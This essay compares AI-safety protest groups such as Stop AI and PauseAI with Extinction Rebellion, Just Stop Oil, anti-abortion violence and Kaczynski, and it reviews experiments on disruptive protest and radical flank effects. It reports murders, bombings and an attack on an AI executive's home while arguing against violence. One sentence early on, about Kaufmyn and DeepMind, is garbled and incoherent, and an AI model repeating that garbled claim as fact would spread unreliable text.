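Extinction Rebellion (XR) started in Britain in 2018 and set out to break the law openly, nonviolently and in large numbers. In April 2019 its supporters occupied bridges and junctions in central London for more than a week, and the police made over 1,000 arrests. Parliament declared a climate emergency on May 1. XR can claim some credit, but a wave of school strikes was also pressuring politicians to act.

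Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion (XR), also co-founded Just Stop Oil, which began in 2022 with a narrower demand than XR's. It wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Its supporters threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting and climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London.

Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, note that three Acts of Parliament since 2022 have widened police powers in England and Wales, and that prison sentences for nonviolent protest have become longer and more common. In July 2024 a judge jailed Hallam for five years and four others for four years each for planning the M25 protests on a video call. An appeal court later shortened all five sentences, Hallam's to four years. Wynd Kaufmyn served seven days, but an activist who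 blocked Google DeepMind's offices in London would face the British laws.

In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its street protests because its demand had become government policy. The Labour Party had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences before it won the 2024 election, but it had other reasons for the promise, and nobody knows how much the protests contributed.

These two groups are evidence against the idea that disruption tends to lead to violence. Police arrested thousands of their supporters, many of whom expected billions of deaths, yet neither group took up violence against people. Sabotage continues, however. An underground British group called Shut the System has claimed responsibility for breaking windows and cutting internet cables at financial companies it blames for climate change. That fits the theory that heavy sentences drive some activists into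 secrecy, but one group is weak evidence.

### A belief in mass killing that rarely leads to violence

Critics of AI campaigners argue that anyone who expects a slaughter has a reason to kill to prevent it. That argument should apply even more strongly to abortion. People who think a fetus is a person believe that American doctors are already killing hundreds of thousands of people a year, at known addresses. An attacker can tell himself that stopping one doctor saves particular lives, but nobody can say that about stopping one AI executive.

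Very few opponents of abortion have used violence. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, has counted 11 murders, 42 bombings and about 200 arsons since 1977. Seven men committed the murders. Roughly one American adult in ten, or more than 20 million people, tells pollsters that abortion should be illegal in all cases. Even if a different person had carried out each attack, only about one in 80,000 of these opponents would have taken part.

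Eleven anti-abortion murders is still a lot for the doctors, receptionists and escorts who had to go to work afterwards. Some of the killers also had a justification for murder that went beyond ordinary anti-abortion belief. In the early 1990s a small circle of activists argued publicly that killing abortion doctors was justified as the defence of others. One of them, Paul Hill, circulated a statement to that effect, and in 1994 he shot dead a doctor and the man escorting him. The large anti-abortion organisations rejected the doctrine. If the spread of this doctrine mattered more than the ordinary belief, people worried about AI should pay less attention to forecasts of extinction and more to anyone who argues that murder is a reasonable response to them.

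The violence also made things harder for nonviolent activists. From the late 1980s, Operation Rescue organised mass sit-ins at clinic doors that led to tens of thousands of arrests. After the first murder of a doctor, in 1993, Congress passed a law making it a federal crime to obstruct a clinic, and the blockades soon dwindled. The sit-ins had already given legislators a motive, but the murder made the law much easier to pass. Some people have wondered whether ending the blockades pushed a few activists towards guns, since four of the 11 murders came in the seven months after the law took effect. Hill had been defending such killings before that, so the law can't fully explain his case.

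The economists Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer studied three decades of violence against abortion clinics and found that it reduced abortions in the targeted areas. The overall effect was much smaller because many women travelled elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about AI when he says that other developers would carry on. Computing work is also easier to move than patients are.

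The anti-abortion movement's greatest victory came in 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Its supporters had spent 49 years winning elections, getting sympathetic judges appointed and bringing lawsuits. This is an encouraging precedent for lawful methods, but it offers little reassurance to people who think only three years remain to prevent an AI catastrophe.

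### A theory of technology and no movement

Kaczynski was a mathematician who resigned from the University of California, Berkeley, and moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which injured 23 people and killed three: the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist. He also maimed a computer scientist and a geneticist. None of them had much influence over the course of technology.

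In 1995 Ted Kaczynski offered to stop his bombings if a major newspaper printed his 35,000-word manifesto, and *The Washington Post* published it that September. He argued that modern technology deprives people of the chance to meet their needs by their own efforts, and that people could not keep its good parts without the bad, so the whole system had to collapse. He admitted killing people to draw public attention to these ideas.

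A few paragraphs of Kaczynski's manifesto concern intelligent machines. He thought people might hand over more and more decisions until they depended on the machines too much to switch them off. He did not expect the machines to seize power. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found this passage disturbing and reprinted it in a 2000 *Wired* essay that called for people to give up some dangerous lines of research. Joy considered Kaczynski a murderer, and one of Joy's friends had been among the victims, but he took the argument seriously and proposed a remedy that depends on persuading people.

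Kaczynski had no group to expel him or moderator to warn him. His brother David recognised the ideas and phrasing in the manifesto and went to the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. Stop AI's members gave a similar warning about Sam Kirchner. In both cases, the warning came from people who knew the man and sympathised with him. The bombings drew readers to Kaczynski's writing, some of whom now imitate him, but did not slow the development of computers.

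### How observers judge disruptive protesters

These histories can't show what the same movements would have achieved with other tactics. Experiments can come closer, because researchers randomly assign participants to read about different protests.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found in six experiments that people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, meaning harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. The protests included blocking motorways and vandalising property, for causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Participants tended to see these actions as immoral and felt less connected to the protesters, so they identified less with the movement. The dilemma is that the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

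James Ozden, who founded the British protest research group Social Change Lab and has worked with XR, objects that the experiments show every participant a protest, whereas in real life a peaceful march may get no coverage. An action that impresses each viewer less might still win more support overall by reaching many more people. This is a fair criticism of any study that only compares a blockade with a march. But reaching more people helps only if the protest makes the average viewer at least slightly more favourable, and it does more damage if the protest makes them less favourable.

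A large French experiment suggests that extreme protest makes the average person less favourable to the movement behind it. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that researchers divided a representative sample of 8,001 people between a control condition and reading about one of four actions: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with the control condition, the extreme actions reduced support for the protesting group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. The reductions were larger for more extreme actions.

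Two smaller studies found less harm to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that Nylund and colleagues showed descriptions of protests to 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Blockades and spray paint made people think worse of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement or for climate action. The French result deserves more weight on this point because these studies had fewer than 700 participants in total and could easily have missed a small effect that a study of 8,001 people would detect.

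### Do radicals help the moderates?

Even unpopular protesters might help their cause by making other campaigners look reasonable. In 1984, the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radicals can increase or reduce support for its moderates. He found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations in the 1960s as more militant ones became prominent. He counted Martin Luther King's organisation among the militants, so "radical" here can describe groups much tamer than the word suggests.

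In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the idea in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants. Everyone read about two groups in the same movement. The first had either moderate or far-reaching demands and used either peaceful or radical tactics. The second was always the same moderate group, which held peaceful demonstrations. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking offices, throwing blood and entrails on the street and, in some cases, advocating violence. In the climate experiment, activists using radical tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

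| Average support for the moderate group | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| First group used peaceful tactics | 5.01 | 69.31 |
| First group used radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.15 |
| Difference, in standard deviations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The two experiments used different scales, so the last row is the one to compare. The effect is real but small. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54 percent of the time. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group using them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained.

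Only the radical group's tactics consistently changed support for the moderates. When only its demands were more extreme, such as an end to all fossil fuels within a year, that support didn't change. On this evidence, Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes would have done little for people who wanted a six-month pause, because all he did was publish an article, which is not a radical tactic. Many people in the AI debate nonetheless assume that extreme proposals make milder ones look sensible.

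Simpson and colleagues note that their method favours a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast. With a longer gap, the bad impression of the first group might have made participants think worse of the second. They also warn that opponents can weaken or even reverse the effect by persuading the public that radicals and moderates are the same people. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Garry Tan and others tried to persuade the public that PauseAI was no different from the radicals.

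Just Stop Oil's M25 protests in November 2022 provided a test outside the laboratory. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample just before and just after the protests. Of the 1,741 people in the first round, 1,415 answered both times. Markus Ostarek and colleagues reported in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

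The protests probably caused only part of that rise, because the COP27 climate summit took place at the same time. On the survey's scale, each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that awareness of the protests accounted for 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support, or about a third of a very small change.

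Just Stop Oil did not make people more supportive of climate policies either. The survey found a slight decline in support, too small to distinguish from chance, and some signs of polarisation. As they heard more about Just Stop Oil, people who already disliked environmental groups seemed to turn against climate policy, while sympathisers seemed to become more supportive. These results might satisfy an activist seeking donations for Friends of the Earth more than one seeking legislation.

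Other researchers have not reliably reproduced the effect. In the French experiment, which had a sample nearly three times as large as that of Simpson and colleagues, extreme tactics did not help a moderate climate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments with invented newspaper articles, one about sustainable catering at a British university (485 participants) and one about fracking in the United States (455). A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radicals sometimes strengthen moderates and sometimes weaken them, and that harm is more likely when violence is involved. Moderates can benefit even if people dislike the radicals, but only if people understand the grievance and feel that nobody has crossed a moral line.

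A blockade by Stop AI could conceivably help PauseAI on these terms, but a firebomb almost certainly could not. Even a blockade would help only if people knew both groups and could tell them apart. After the M25 protests, 92 percent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, a figure Social Change Lab thinks is inflated. No AI protest group is nearly as well known. PauseAI and Stop AI also have such similar names and aims that many newspaper readers probably assume they are one organisation, so Stop AI's actions are more likely to hurt PauseAI's reputation than to make it look better by comparison.

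### Riots, elections and revolutions

Experiments measure opinions a few minutes after someone has read a few paragraphs, but a 2020 study by the political scientist Omar Wasow measured votes. He compared U.S. counties near Black-led protests in the 1960s with similar counties farther away. In counties where at least 90 percent of residents were white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the presidential vote share of the Democrats, by then the party more closely aligned with civil rights, by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which the protesters used violence lowered that share by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

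Places where riots broke out may have differed from other places in other ways, so Wasow used rainfall as a natural experiment. After King's assassination on April 4, 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places. Rain keeps people indoors, and a wet week in April should not otherwise affect how a county votes in November. Using rainfall to predict where unrest occurred, he estimated that it lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in heavily white counties. Rain just before the assassination, or later that month when the unrest had mostly ended, had no such link to the vote. He also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the unrest, and Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three quarters of the runs.

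Ryan Enos, another political scientist, urged caution in Stanford Social Innovation Review about applying this finding today, because racial tension was then near its peak for the century and the destruction was far greater than anything recent. By contrast, he and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot mobilised some voters and increased support for spending on schools. The burning of one gate in San Francisco was far smaller in scale than either case.

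Wasow's explanation may apply more widely than his numerical results. Front pages focused on civil rights after nonviolent protests, and on riots and public order after violent ones. German newspapers have treated even nonviolent road blockades much like violent protests. Meyer and colleagues, whose study Climate Matters also describes, found that coverage of the climate group Last Generation focused on extremism and crime, while coverage of the more conventional Fridays for Future usually mentioned its demands. After the attack on Altman's home, commentators likewise argued much more about who had incited it than about whether AI was dangerous.

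Campaigners who defend nonviolence most often cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth began the work expecting to show that violence was more successful. The two researchers studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that about 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people, including the relatives and friends of soldiers and officials, who may then refuse to obey orders.

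The main objection is that movements choose their methods to suit their circumstances. People may be more likely to take up arms where a government is too brutal for marches, so violent campaigns would fail more often even if violence made no difference. Critics add that many uprisings classified as nonviolent included riots and stone-throwing. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful since 2010, though so have violent ones.

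A more basic difficulty for AI is that all of these campaigns tried to overthrow a government or free a territory, and none tried to get a technology regulated. XR nevertheless based its strategy partly on Chenoweth's finding that governments almost always fell once 3.5 percent of the population took part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, compared with the nearly 200 who marched on the AI companies' offices in March 2026.

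### What researchers have tested about AI

No known study published up to early December 2026 has measured how the public reacts to blockades, hunger strikes or violence over AI. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab writes that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. The group has a reason to stress the lack of research because it is asking for $52,750 to do some, but nothing contradicts its claim with regard to protest tactics. Its proposed experiments would compare messages about different harms, including lost jobs, surveillance and extinction, but not tactics such as marches and blockades.

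*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports one such test, with 1,063 respondents. Of the themes it covered, existential risk mobilised people the least. That is a problem for groups whose main message is extinction, and it supports Stop AI's decision to talk about jobs and surveillance as well. But a message that moves few people may still move the ones who chain themselves to doors, and they would barely show up in a survey of the general public.

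In a 2026 trial, Ostarek and colleagues gave about 3,500 British adults short texts on the right to protest. Only the text with examples of successful protests changed what people did, raising the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP by two percentage points. Warnings that the right was under threat did not change behaviour. In the same research, 73 percent thought that protest rarely or never makes a difference. If people are as pessimistic about protest over AI, telling them that it can succeed may recruit more of them than repeating warnings that AI will kill them.

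### Where the comparison breaks down

Earth First! could show reporters felled trees, and climate campaigners can point to measured warming as well as to forecasts. People who fear superintelligence are trying to prevent something that has not happened and may never happen. This weakens their case for drastic action, because bystanders can't check whether the harm is real. The older movements also had decades to see which tactics failed and try others. AI campaigners who believe time is short don't expect that chance, and if they are wrong, their haste may do lasting damage.

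The AI industry is also unusually concentrated. A few firms in a few cities build the most advanced systems, whereas loggers worked across whole forests and oil comes from thousands of fields. This concentration makes the companies easier to picket and regulate, but it also gives a violent person a short list of well-known targets. It doesn't make physical disruption much more effective, because the computers are in distant data centres and the staff of a blocked office can work from home.

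Unlike any oil company's chief executive, several AI executives have more or less warned that their product might kill everyone and asked governments for help in slowing down. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, Holdo (2026) counts the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI among the many people who think the technology has accelerated out of control. He quotes Max Tegmark's complaint that Kaufmyn went to jail for a nonviolent protest while executives who say their products may cause extinction did not. Executives who share the fear can be persuaded by evidence in a way that a logging company never could, though they also have billions of dollars at stake in the next model.

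The radical flank effect is harder to apply to the debate over AI. In the experiments, the moderates who benefited were other activists, but the most prominent advocate of a moderate AI slowdown is Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies that protesters want to stop. If Stop AI's blockades make anyone look reasonable by comparison, it might be him. The blockades could then help to pass the limited rules he favours without bringing the ban that Stop AI wants any closer.

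The AI movement is also younger and less organised than the ones it resembles. In a 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence, a member of Social Change Lab described resistance to AI as scattered and local, in contrast to a climate movement that had united many separate concerns. That description is already a little out of date, since nurses and climate activists joined the national walkout of October 2026. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the lab's view that social movements may be "particularly well-suited to respond" to a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. It also cites a British survey in which 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Campaigners against abortion or fossil fuels had to fight for decades against people who wanted what the campaigners were trying to ban. Most of the public already agrees with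 AI campaigners that rules are needed, so these campaigners have more to gain from an ordinary mass movement and more to lose from a tactic that puts people off.
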